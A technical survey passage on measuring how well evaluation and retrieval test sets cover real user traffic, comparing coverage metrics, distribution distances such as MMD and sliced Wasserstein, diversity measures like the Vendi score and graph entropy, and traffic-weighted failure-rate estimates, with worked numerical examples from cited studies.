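Two studies have computed coverage for retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents for the ones that answer a query. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer from those documents. Coverage is easier to measure for these systems than for a chat model because the developer has the whole collection.

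Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) examined three public benchmarks in *Coverage, Not Averages*. The one they discuss most, NFCorpus, has 3,633 medical documents and 323 test queries. They used a language model to extract about 24,000 entities, which are things and concepts mentioned in the documents, such as "cranberry juice" or "Cox regression". They then embedded and clustered these entities. A document belongs to every cluster that contains one of its entities, so the clusters overlap, unlike the regions in the formulas above.

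They measured region coverage by counting a cluster as touched if any query contained one of its entities. They also reported the share of documents in clusters with at least five queries, which is C_m with m = 5 and documents in place of traffic. They then had a language model write new queries from sampled documents, and at each step kept the candidate that best filled the remaining gaps. The number of queries stayed comparable.

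| Collection | Queries | Clusters touched | Documents in clusters with five or more queries | Clusters without a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | Original | 50.9% | 11% | 182 |
| | Coverage-aware | 90.3% | 53% | 36 |
| FiQA (finance) | Original | 60.9% | 38% | 232 |
| | Coverage-aware | 100% | 56% | 0 |
| SciDocs (science) | Original | 89.2% | 48% | 69 |
| | Coverage-aware | 99.7% | 65% | 2 |

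The generated queries were bound to score better, since the procedure selected them for coverage. The FiQA figures are more instructive because they show that a perfect score on one measure can accompany a mediocre score on another. Every cluster contains at least one new query, but 44 percent of the documents are still not in any cluster with five queries.

The untouched clusters in NFCorpus contain more than 1,700 documents and mostly concern research methods, such as survival statistics and the design of clinical trials. Klearman and colleagues wrote queries for two untouched clusters and ran three retrieval methods on them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for the quality of the first ten results, the methods scored between 0.80 and 0.87 on cancer cell lines, but between 0.34 and 0.48 on statistical methods. Retrieval can therefore work well or badly in an untouched cluster, and nobody can tell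 which without testing it.

The 50.9 percent figure depends heavily on the counting method. The main results give 182 clusters without a query, but an appendix gives 42. Both numbers imply a total of about 371 clusters, so coverage is 51 percent by the first count and 89 percent by the second. The researchers don't explain the difference. One possible cause is that in the main results they match a query to the clusters of the entities it contains, but elsewhere in the paper they assign each query to the cluster of the document that answers it.

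They also varied the clustering resolution, which changed the number of clusters from 155 to 669. Several of their findings about retrieval quality held at every resolution. But they don't give coverage at each resolution, even though coverage is the quantity that resolution affects most directly.

Broestl and colleagues, at Boston Consulting Group, use distances instead of counts. They cut the documents into chunks, embed the chunks and the test questions with the same model, and find the distance from each chunk to the nearest question. Their basic coverage is one minus the average of these distances:

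C_basic = 1 − (1/n) Σ min_j d(c_i, q_j)

Here c_1 to c_n are the chunks and q_j are the questions left after a filter removes those that look unrelated to the rest. For the documentation of a software product, with 415 chunks and 31 questions from the product team, basic coverage was 69.4 percent, and four of the five document clusters had gaps. Adding questions that a language model wrote on the neglected themes raised coverage to 77.6 percent.

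The researchers say that these percentages are useful only for comparing test sets or parts of a collection. The percentages are not shares of anything. In another trial, the researchers mixed an investment fund's prospectus with a document about bird species and asked five questions, all about the fund. The two clusters on the fund scored about 87 percent, but the cluster on birds still scored 43.2 percent. The researchers also say that a score of 100 percent would be undesirable because the questions would then merely duplicate the documents.

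They also define a weighted coverage that is supposed to give larger clusters more influence. It averages the distances within each cluster, then weights each cluster by its number of chunks. Averaging already divides by that number, so the weights cancel out and weighted coverage equals basic coverage, whatever the clusters are. In a third version, which does depend on the clusters, a question covers a cluster only if it lies within a threshold distance of the cluster's centre, and clusters that no question covers contribute zero.

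Both studies measure the coverage of documents, not of user traffic. These can differ because a collection may contain hundreds of documents that nobody asks about and none on a topic that users keep asking about. Klearman and colleagues chose documents because the distribution of real queries is often unknown, especially before a system has users. The formulas also apply to a chat model if traffic prompts replace documents, but the percentages don't, so an evaluator can't infer from the NFCorpus results what share of ordinary conversations a typical chat benchmark covers.

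### Distances between whole distributions

An evaluator can also compare the whole set of test embeddings with the whole set of traffic embeddings, without dividing the space into regions. Two distances are commonly used for this.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, rests on a simple idea. If the tests and the traffic come from the same distribution, a test should resemble a traffic prompt as much as two tests resemble each other and two traffic prompts resemble each other. A kernel k(x, y), usually a Gaussian one like those in the membership boundary described earlier, measures the resemblance. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula, which goes back to Gretton and colleagues:

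MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)] + E[k(Y, Y′)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) between the traffic and a test set is the average kernel value between two independent traffic prompts, minus twice the average between a traffic prompt and a test prompt, plus the average between two independent test prompts. If these averages are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.70, then MMD² = 0.30 − 2(0.25) + 0.70 = 0.50. The largest term comes from the similarity of the test prompts to each other, so a narrow test set can have a large MMD even if it lies in the middle of the traffic.

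With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical. An analyst also has to choose the kernel's width, which is commonly set to the median distance between all pairs of prompts. Two finite samples also differ by chance, by an amount that depends on their sizes. To allow for this, the analyst can pool the samples, divide the pool at random many times, and check whether the actual MMD exceeds nearly all of the values from the random divisions.

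Sliced Wasserstein distance builds on the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points on a line, which measures how far one set would have to move to turn into the other. The analyst sorts both sets and pairs the points in order. If the traffic lies at 0, 2 and 4 and the tests at 1, 2 and 9, the pairs differ by 1, 0 and 5. The squared Wasserstein distance W² is the mean of the squared differences, 26/3 or about 8.7, so the distance is about 2.9.

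Finding the cheapest movement is slow in a space with many dimensions, where there is no natural order to sort by. The sliced version therefore projects both sets onto a line through the space, computes the distance on that line, and averages over all directions. *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (2026) defines it as:

SW²(P, Q) = ∫ W²(P_θ, Q_θ) dσ(θ)

P_θ and Q_θ are the two distributions projected onto direction θ, and σ gives every direction equal weight. In practice, the analyst averages over a few hundred random directions.

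Sliced Wasserstein distances look small in embeddings with many dimensions. *Fast Optimal Transport through Sliced Wasserstein Generalized Geodesics* (2023) points out that many projections then give distances close to zero, because most random directions are nearly at right angles to any particular difference. If one set is a copy of the other shifted by a length s in D dimensions, the sliced distance is s/√D. In 384 dimensions, a shift of 0.4 gives only 0.02. For comparison, two unrelated texts whose unit-length embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0 are 1.41 apart.

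Both distances are symmetric, so they can't be used to tell whether the test set is missing prompts that users send or includes prompts that users don't send. They also have no natural threshold for "close". The obvious baseline is the distance between two samples of real traffic.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) include such a yardstick in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They compared 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat with conversations in which language models played the user. A model described the user's behavior in each conversation, and the researchers embedded the descriptions and grouped them into 500 k-means clusters. They then compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.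 As a baseline, they matched each real conversation with one by a different user who had a similar goal. The divergence between real users was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing, far below the 0.246 and 0.411 for even the closest of 24 simulators.

The study also found that the ranking of the simulators barely changed between 50 and 2,000 clusters. The number of clusters therefore seems to matter less when researchers compare several sets on the same map than when they quote a single figure. The choice of text to embed mattered much more. When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators came out close to real users, because the simulated and real conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

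### How far safety benchmarks lie from ordinary chats

AdvBench and HarmBench are widely cited collections of 520 and 400 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared them with 9,089 opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With embeddings from a small open model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the average similarity was about 0.19 within the benchmarks and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and chat prompts. An older representation based on word counts gave almost the same result, 0.18 and 0.057. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic.

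That conclusion is correct, but the similarities are weaker evidence of distance than they seem. They omit the remaining term in the formula for MMD, which is the average similarity between two chat prompts, s. Ordinary chats cover so many subjects that s is probably low too. If it were also 0.055, benchmark prompts would be as similar to chat prompts, on average, as chat prompts are to each other. The gap between 0.19 and 0.055 mainly shows that the benchmarks are narrow. A few hundred chemistry questions taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M itself would presumably show a similar gap, even though they are ordinary traffic.

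The benchmarks differ from the chats whatever the missing value, s, is. With cosine similarity as the kernel, MMD² is 0.19 + s − 2 × 0.055, which is at least 0.08 if s isn't negative.

Kaur also computed MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance. The reported distances range from 0.014 to 0.022 between the two benchmarks and from 0.014 to 0.020 between the benchmarks and the chats, but Kaur doesn't say which measure they come from. Their size fits sliced Wasserstein distance, because a squared difference of 0.08 between the average embeddings, spread over 384 dimensions, implies a sliced distance of at least √(0.08/384), or about 0.014. Being close to zero therefore doesn't make these distances negligible.

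AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as each is from ordinary chat traffic, so by this measure they are hardly redundant. The ranges therefore fit poorly with Kaur's conclusion that the benchmarks sample "a narrow, partially redundant region" of adversarial prompts. If the two occupied much the same small region, they should be closer to each other than to the chat traffic.

The ranges also don't show whether a given distance is large, because Kaur gives no distance between two samples of chats. Measuring one would take little compute. One could draw 400 chat prompts at random, measure their distance to the remaining ones, and repeat this a few hundred times. A distance of 0.014 would be large if the result were typically 0.003, but only slightly more than chance if it were typically 0.012. The sample should have 400 prompts because small samples differ more by chance,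 which may also have inflated the distance between the two benchmarks.

The result also depends on which chats are used. Kaur removed duplicates, so a prompt that users typed two hundred times counts once, and the sample describes the variety of prompts better than their frequency. The users behind LMSYS-Chat-1M are also unusual. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared chat collections and benchmarks with about two million queries extracted from a large archive of web pages. Prompts from the Chatbot Arena website, including those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, were more technical than the web queries. ShareGPT, which comes from ChatGPT's much larger user base, was the collection closest to the web queries.

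Ni and colleagues then used closeness to build a test set. They matched each web query with the most similar question in a pool of existing benchmarks. The matched questions produced a ranking of models that correlated at up to 0.96 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena votes. But closeness of topic alone didn't guarantee agreement with the votes. BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, overlaps well with the web queries, yet its ranking correlated at only 0.37. GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, reached 0.78. The researchers suspect that question difficulty also matters.

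If a benchmark is meant to represent ordinary questions, distance from real traffic is a defect. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026), for example, found that benchmark questions concentrate on atmospheric science, while real users ask about many aspects of climate change. HarmBench has a different purpose. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), it mainly measures whether a model reliably refuses harmful requests when someone tries to get around its safeguards.

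Few ordinary users make such requests. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a serious crime, a representative sample of 400 prompts would contain 0.04 of them on average, so most samples would contain none. A test of refusals has to include a much larger share of these prompts, which makes it less like ordinary traffic on any of these measures. *SafeSearch* (2025) rated several sets of queries on qualities such as authenticity and representativeness, and gave the lowest score to 51 percent of HarmBench's prompts and to none of 500 from WildChat. HarmBench's prompts scored low because they were openly malicious, which is also why they are useful for testing refusals.

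Kaur acknowledges this and limits the finding to ordinary use. An adversarial benchmark could be far from everyday chats but close to real attackers' requests, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those requests to check it against. An adversarial purpose still doesn't justify every kind of distance. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard benchmarks in English, with their own assumptions about who attacks a model and how. Such a benchmark may match attacks in one country but miss those the same model receives elsewhere. To find out, an evaluator would have to measure coverage of ordinary and hostile traffic separately, each with its own weights, because hostile traffic would be too small a share to affect a combined figure much.

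## Measuring the diversity of an evaluation set

An evaluator needs a sample of traffic to measure coverage, and sometimes there is none. Kaur knew of no large public collection of attackers' requests, and a product that has not launched has no users. The evaluator can still measure diversity, which is how varied the prompts in a set are, because this requires no comparison to traffic.

An evaluation set can have high diversity and low coverage, or the reverse. In the five-region map from the coverage example, a set with three tests each in regions B, C, D and E is varied but misses region A, which receives half of the traffic. The original set, with nine tests in A and three in B, is much less varied but covers 75 percent of the traffic. Or suppose a bank uses a model only to block lost cards, and 95 percent of its users ask for that. Two hundred prompts about lost cards have little diversity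 but cover 95 percent of the traffic. Adding poems and chemistry questions would make the set more diverse without making it a better test of the bank's system.

Researchers often use "diversity" and "coverage" to mean the same thing. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) treats them as interchangeable because in its examples, such as generating candidate molecules, the aim is to reach every part of a space of possible outputs. A survey, *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), describes diversity as the "self-similarity" or "coverage" of data. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) distinguishes the two, saying that measures that compare a set with a reference collection define diversity as coverage of that collection, whereas its own measure needs no reference.

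Work on training data shows how the two goals can conflict. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, selected subsets of a large web crawl. A random subset, which roughly keeps the proportions of the crawl, had a Vendi score of 168 (the formula follows below). Their own method reached 204. It repeatedly adds the documents with the highest leverage score:

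ℓ(z) = Σ z_i² / (σ_i² + λ)

Here z_i is the document's component along the i-th main direction of the data selected so far, σ_i² is the share of those data that already lies along that direction, and λ is a small constant. Dividing by σ_i² favours directions that are still rare, so the method deliberately departs from the crawl's proportions. This can help in training, but choosing test prompts this way would over-represent unusual ones.

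### Variety, balance and disparity

Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, split diversity into three components in 2007. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, apply the scheme to text. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. Four sets of twelve prompts illustrate this:

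- *Two topics:* six prompts on mortgages and six on sourdough bread.
- *Four topics:* three prompts each on mortgages, sourdough bread, Python errors and Greek verbs. The variety is higher.
- *Uneven:* nine prompts on mortgages and one on each of the other three topics. The variety is the same as with four even topics, but the balance is lower.
- *Related:* three prompts each on mortgages, pensions, savings accounts and car loans. Variety and balance match the second set, but the disparity is lower.

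### Four formulas

The most common measure is mean pairwise distance, the average distance between two prompts in the set:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) Σ_(i<j) d_ij

Here n is the number of prompts and d_ij is usually one minus the cosine similarity of prompts i and j. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, uses mean pairwise distance to measure how varied a model's replies are. The average similarity of 0.19 that Kaur found within the red-team benchmarks corresponds to a mean pairwise distance of 0.81.

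Entropy over clusters needs a map of regions. If p_k is the share of the test set in cluster k, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to read. It equals 4 when four clusters have equal shares, and less when the shares differ.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, applies the same formula without clusters. The analyst writes the similarities between all pairs of prompts into an n × n matrix K, with ones on the diagonal, and computes the eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n of K/n. These are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of the shares:

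VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

With cosine similarity, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one of several perpendicular directions in embedding space. For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2. If s = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75. Three quarters of the set lies along the direction the prompts share, and one quarter along the direction in which they differ. If s = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the score is 1.

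Graph entropy treats the prompts as a network in which every prompt has a link to every other. For each prompt i, the analyst divides its distance to every other prompt by the sum of those distances, takes the entropy of the resulting shares, and adds up the entropies of all prompts:

f_ij = d_ij / Σ_k d_ik

G = −Σ_i Σ_j f_ij ln f_ij

The result is highest when every prompt is equally far from all the others.

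The next table applies the four formulas to the four sets of twelve prompts. For simplicity, it assumes that prompts on the same topic have identical embeddings, that unrelated topics have a similarity of 0, and that the four financial topics have a similarity of 0.6 with one another.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | exp(H) over topics | Vendi score | Graph entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two topics | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 21.5 |
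| Four topics | 0.82 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 26.4 |
| Uneven | 0.45 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 17.1 |
| Related | 0.33 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

Entropy over topics doesn't depend on how related the topics are, because the formula contains no distances between clusters. The Vendi score responds to all three components of diversity, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether a value between 2 and 3 reflects few topics, an uneven spread or closely related topics.

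Graph entropy also fails to distinguish the related topics from the unrelated ones, because it measures how even the distances are rather than how large. The formula divides by the sum of the distances, so shrinking all distances by the same factor doesn't change the result. Three near-identical prompts, each at a distance of 0.02 from the others, have a graph entropy of 2.08, the maximum for three prompts. If two prompts are 0.1 apart and the third is 0.9 from both, the graph entropy is lower, at 1.34.

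### Where the popular measure misleads

Mean pairwise distance can mislead, as Mironov and Prokhorenkova show with sixteen points in a square of side 1. The mean distance is highest, at 0.91, when four points lie in each corner, and only 0.71 when the points are spread over the whole square. An evaluator who chose test prompts to maximise this measure would tend to collect near-copies of a few extreme prompts and leave the middle of the embedding space empty.

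The measure also levels off as the number of groups grows. In a large set made up of m equally large, unrelated groups, it is about 1 − 1/m. Going from ten groups to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95, but doubles the Vendi score from 10 to 20 if the prompts within each group are identical. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), which presents software for computing 22 diversity measures, reports the same pattern in real text, using samples of 1,000 lines drawn from one, two, three and four sources.

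| Sources | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score | Graph entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.812 | 90.1 | 6,898.4 |
| News and scientific abstracts | 0.917 | 137.6 | 6,897.5 |
| The same and GitHub | 0.941 | 178.8 | 6,900.9 |
| The same and YouTube | 0.952 | 202.7 | 6,902.2 |

Graph entropy barely changes across the four mixtures, and it falls slightly when the abstracts are added to the news. Its maximum for 1,000 texts is 1,000 × ln 999, or about 6,906.8, and all four mixtures score within 0.15 percent of that. The order of the scores may still be informative, but readers need to know the maximum to interpret a difference of four points.

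The Vendi score is also flawed, because it can fall when a set becomes more spread out. When Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed three points on a circle and moved one away from the other two, the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. With cosine similarity, the formula gives two embeddings that point in opposite directions a score of 1, the same as two identical embeddings, so moving a point far enough past a right angle can lower the score. This probably matters little for prompts, since the embeddings of two texts seldom point in opposite directions.

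Mironov and Prokhorenkova say a diversity measure should have three properties. It should rise whenever any distance between items grows, rise when a new item replaces a duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing measures they examined has all three. They constructed two that do, but both are NP-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large sets. They suggest that such measures could still work for about a hundred items, the size of some small evaluation sets.

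### What an effective number counts

The Vendi score is an effective number, a concept from ecology. A population has an effective number of n if its n species are equally common, and close to 1 if a single species dominates. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment, lists a replication principle, under which combining n equally large and equally diverse populations with no species in common gives a population n times as diverse as each of them. The Vendi score is Friedman and Dieng's version of an effective number and takes similarity into account, so a test set with a score of 20 is as diverse as 20 completely dissimilar prompts.

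A test set with a Vendi score of 20 can contain far more than twenty independent tests. If an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts from traffic independently of one another, they are 10,000 independent tests of the failure rate, however similar many of them are. Each prompt adds information about how often the model fails, but the Vendi score stops growing. With cosine similarity, it can't exceed the number of dimensions of the embedding, which is 384 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

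The score also describes only the prompts. How much information related tests provide depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated, which the next section covers under effective sample size. The question about the daily dose of paracetamol and the one about the pharmacist's advice might have a similarity of 0.9, which gives a Vendi score of 1.2, although a model could easily pass one and fail the other. Conversely, counting the letters in "strawberry" and counting the syllables in a Portuguese poem could be far apart in the embedding space, but a model that counts badly would fail both. *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), a study of document retrieval, uses the Vendi score to count "geometrically distinct embeddings" and similarly distinguishes these from distinct pieces of evidence.

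A Vendi score depends on both the similarity function and the size of the set. According to *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024), scores from fewer than 10,000 items can settle near the value for the whole population if the function has a limited number of dimensions, as cosine similarity does. Scores with a Gaussian kernel did not settle in the experiments, so part of the difference between a small and a large test set may come from size alone. Measures that add up over items, such as graph entropy, also grow with the size of the set. To compare AdvBench's 520 prompts with HarmBench's 400, an evaluator should draw random subsets of equal size.

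The other choice is how much rare prompts count. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with a setting called the order, q:

VS_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The ordinary score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. For a test set with ninety copies of one prompt and ten copies of an unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the ordinary score is 1.38. At order 0.1 the score is 1.90, because the rare prompt counts almost as much as the common one, and at infinite order it is 1.11. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order therefore suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the set includes unusual uses.

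### EmbDivBench

Su, Wegmann and colleagues used a benchmark called EmbDivBench to test how the measures behave on thousands of real texts, which the formulas alone don't show. They collected 21 embedding-based measures and sorted them into four families.

| Family | Measures | What they use | Best measure on real text | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 | Distances between pairs of texts | Chamfer distance | 0.82 |
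| Geometry | 6 | The extent or volume of the set | Cluster inertia | 0.85 |
| Distribution | 5 | How evenly the set fills directions or bins | Vendi score | 0.77 |
| Graph | 2 | A network with distances as links | Graph entropy | 0.88 |

Chamfer distance is the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour. Cluster inertia is J, the quantity that k-means minimises, computed with 200 clusters.

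For each component of diversity, the researchers built five sets of 10,000 items whose true ranking on that component they knew. To vary variety, they used 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 categories. To vary balance, they kept 50 categories and shifted the shares from equal to one category holding half of the items and the next four holding 30 percent. To vary disparity, they kept 50 equal categories but placed them in 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 broader groups, since categories in the same group lie closer together. They repeated each series with five random seeds.

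They did this with two kinds of data. The simulated data consist of random points around chosen centres in 384 dimensions, so the categories are exact and no embedding model is involved. The real data are sentences from English Wikipedia, with the encyclopaedia's topics as categories and its broader domains as groups. They embedded the sentences with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model Kaur used. They computed the measures from the embeddings alone, without using the categories.

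The researchers judged each measure by the rank correlation between its scores and the true order of the five sets. This is 1 if the order is correct, −1 if it is reversed, and 0.9 if two neighbouring sets are swapped. They considered a measure good if its correlation averaged at least 0.9 on every component, with a standard deviation of at most 0.1 across seeds. Six measures, including mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and graph entropy, met this standard on the simulated data, but none met it on the Wikipedia sentences.

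Mean pairwise distance did especially poorly on real text, where its average correlation fell to about half its value on the simulated data. Su and colleagues advise against using it and recommend graph entropy as the best single choice, followed by the Vendi score. Disparity was the hardest component to measure in both kinds of data. The log-determinant ordered the simulated sets perfectly by disparity but reached a correlation of only 0.24 on Wikipedia, and even graph entropy reached only 0.80.

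No measure responded to only one of the three components, which are variety, balance and disparity. To count as specific, a measure had to reach 0.9 on one component and stay between −0.2 and 0.2 on the other two. An evaluator whose test set scores higher after adding prompts therefore can't attribute the rise to new topics. A more even spread over the old topics could have the same effect. With a map of regions, it is simpler to compute the components separately. Variety is the number of regions with tests, balance is the entropy over regions, and disparity is the average distance between the centres of the regions with tests. Any instability in the regions makes these numbers unstable too.

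Graph entropy is high for a set of near-copies that are all equally similar, despite the set's low diversity. The benchmark behind the recommendation of graph entropy includes no such set, because every set in it contains at least ten distinct categories. A real test set could have this problem, for example if a language model wrote 200 paraphrases of one question. Mean pairwise distance would be low in that case, so it is still worth computing as a check, despite its poor results.

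The Wikipedia categories are also imperfect topic labels. One of the researchers read 750 of the sentences and found that 134, or 17.9 percent, did not support their label. For example, a sentence about where Gerhard Fisher studied electronics is labeled "Prisons" because he invented a metal detector that prisons use. The researchers argue that such errors affect all five levels of a series alike and so do not change their order. They found no significant trend, but they checked only 50 sentences per level. In the variety series, the error rate ranged from 12 percent with ten topics to 28 percent with thirty. The errors may therefore explain part of the drop from simulated to real data.

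A larger limitation for evaluators is that EmbDivBench contains encyclopaedia sentences of 100 to 300 characters, not prompts. Prompts range from two words to pages of pasted code, and they often differ in the task or the user's false beliefs rather than in topic. All three questions about paracetamol, for example, would belong to a single Wikipedia topic. The benchmark also tests only the order of the scores, so evaluators can't use it to determine how large a difference between two test sets has to be before it matters.

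### Changing the embedding model

The embedding model determines what kind of diversity a score measures. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The Vendi scores were close with an embedding trained on meaning (89.0 for people and 83.8 for models), but with an embedding trained on style, the score for people was about twice the score for models (3.3 and 1.57). Only scores from the same embedding are comparable. A test set written by a language model could likewise cover the same range of topics as real prompts but lack the typing errors, slang and half-finished sentences of real users, and an embedding trained on meaning might not reveal this.

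Two embedding models designed to capture meaning can also give different results. When Su, Wegmann and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test with two larger models, graph measures were still the strongest family and disparity was still the hardest component to measure, but the results for individual measures changed markedly. Mean pairwise distance tracked neither variety nor balance well with MiniLM, tracked both passably with Qwen3, and tracked balance closely but not variety with E5. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Averaged over the three models, the total length of the shortest network connecting all texts correlated better with disparity than graph entropy did (0.70 against 0.61).

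*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) seems to provide evidence to the contrary. It compared six ways of getting language models to propose scientific ideas, some of which let several copies of a model debate. It used five embedding models to compute the Vendi score for sets of five answers to the same request. The ranking of the six systems under MiniLM had an average correlation of 0.93 with the rankings under the other four models, but the scores themselves differed widely. The most diverse system scored 3.04 out of a maximum of 5 with MiniLM, but 1.86 with BGE-base.

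Both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether embeddings agree with one another, using only the Vendi score. EmbDivBench checks whether a measure's order matches a known true order, and the changes described above concern mean pairwise distance and graph entropy.

Large differences in diversity tend to remain when the embedding changes, but the order of similar sets may change. Nguyen and colleagues' own system was far ahead of the other five under every embedding, which raises the correlation. Without it, the average correlation falls to about 0.88. The remaining systems are close together, and the standard form of debate came last under four of the embeddings but fourth under Qwen3. Results for images are similar: *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) found with four embeddings that real images were consistently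 at least as diverse as generated ones.

An evaluator who compares two test sets should therefore use several embeddings and trust only a ranking that holds in all of them. Even then, the embeddings may all miss the same differences. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that, for solutions to mathematical problems, cosine distance picked up coarse surface differences but did not reliably distinguish different approaches. This held for two general embedding models and two built for code. An evaluator can check for this problem by collecting pairs of test prompts that need different answers, such as the questions about paracetamol, and seeing whether any of the embeddings places them further apart than two rewordings of the same question.

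## From test results in each region to an overall failure rate

Evaluators can compute coverage and diversity before the model answers any prompts. A failure rate also depends on the answers and on how the test prompts relate to the ones users send. Suppose a model answers every question about history correctly and every question about medication incorrectly, and half of its users ask about medication. An evaluator draws 1,000 test prompts from a collection in which one prompt in 100,000 is about medication. The test has a 99 percent chance of finding no failures, even though the model fails half the time in use.

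Kaur gives the general form of this counterexample. Let Q be the distribution of the test prompts and P the distribution of the traffic. Suppose all failures lie in an area that has almost no probability under Q and almost all of it under P. A test that finds no failures then limits the failure rate under Q but not under P. Drawing more tests from Q barely helps, so the evaluator needs an assumption that links the two distributions.

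### Weighting each region by its traffic

Software reliability engineers make this link with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the demands that users place on a system. For a language model, this is the prompt distribution. Suppose a map divides all prompts into K regions, where region k receives a share w_k of the traffic and the model fails on a share λ_k of the prompts users send there. The overall failure rate is then:

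λ = Σ w_k λ_k

The equation holds for any division of the prompts because it only groups the failures by region. Estimating the shares and the rates is the difficult part.

The number of regions in which a model fails is therefore a poor measure of its failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

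*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the weighted sum to language models, with named areas such as coding in place of regions. GPT-4o correctly answered about 91 percent of the questions in BoolQ but only 55 percent in RACE-H, both sets of reading-comprehension questions. If users sent only these two kinds of question, GPT-4o would fail about 13 percent of the time when 10 percent of the questions resembled RACE-H, and about 41 percent of the time when 90 percent did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90 and 84 percent on the same two sets, respectively, so the same change would raise its failure rate only from 11 to 15 percent. The traffic shares matter most for a model with uneven abilities, and this paper uses assumed shares.

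A log of past use gives an estimate of the shares. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, propose an interval instead of a single value. If m_k of M logged prompts fall in region k, the expected share lies between these two values:

m_k / (M + s) and (m_k + s) / (M + s)

The constant s sets how much prior beliefs about usage can move the estimate away from the logged shares. With s = 2 and 1,000 logged prompts, a region with 100 of them gets an expected share of 9.98 to 10.18 percent, and a region with none gets 0 to 0.2 percent. These ranges are not confidence intervals, since chance alone could easily move the larger region's observed share by a percentage point.

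### Small cells with one correct label

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adapts the weighted sum to neural networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. The method relies on the observation that, in image collections, images with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart. All inputs in a cell smaller than that distance should therefore share one correct label. The evaluator can then generate as many inputs inside the cell as needed and already know the correct label for each.

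Their running example uses points in a square of side 1, each with one of two labels. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so the researchers cut the square into 250 by 250 cells with sides of 0.004. To estimate each cell's share of the traffic, they placed a smooth bump on every recorded point and added up the bumps, a method called kernel density estimation. They then sampled random points in each cell and counted how often the classifier chose the wrong label. The correct label depended on the kind of cell:

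- *Normal cells* contain recorded points that all have the same label, and the cell takes that label.
- *Empty cells* contain no recorded points. The classifier labels random points in the cell, and its most frequent answer counts as correct.
- *Mixed cells* contain points with different labels, which can happen if the estimated minimum distance is wrong. The researchers assume that the classifier always fails there.

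The weighted sum was 0.49 percent, higher than the plain average of 0.30 percent over the cells, because much of the traffic fell near the border between the two labels, where most of the errors occurred.

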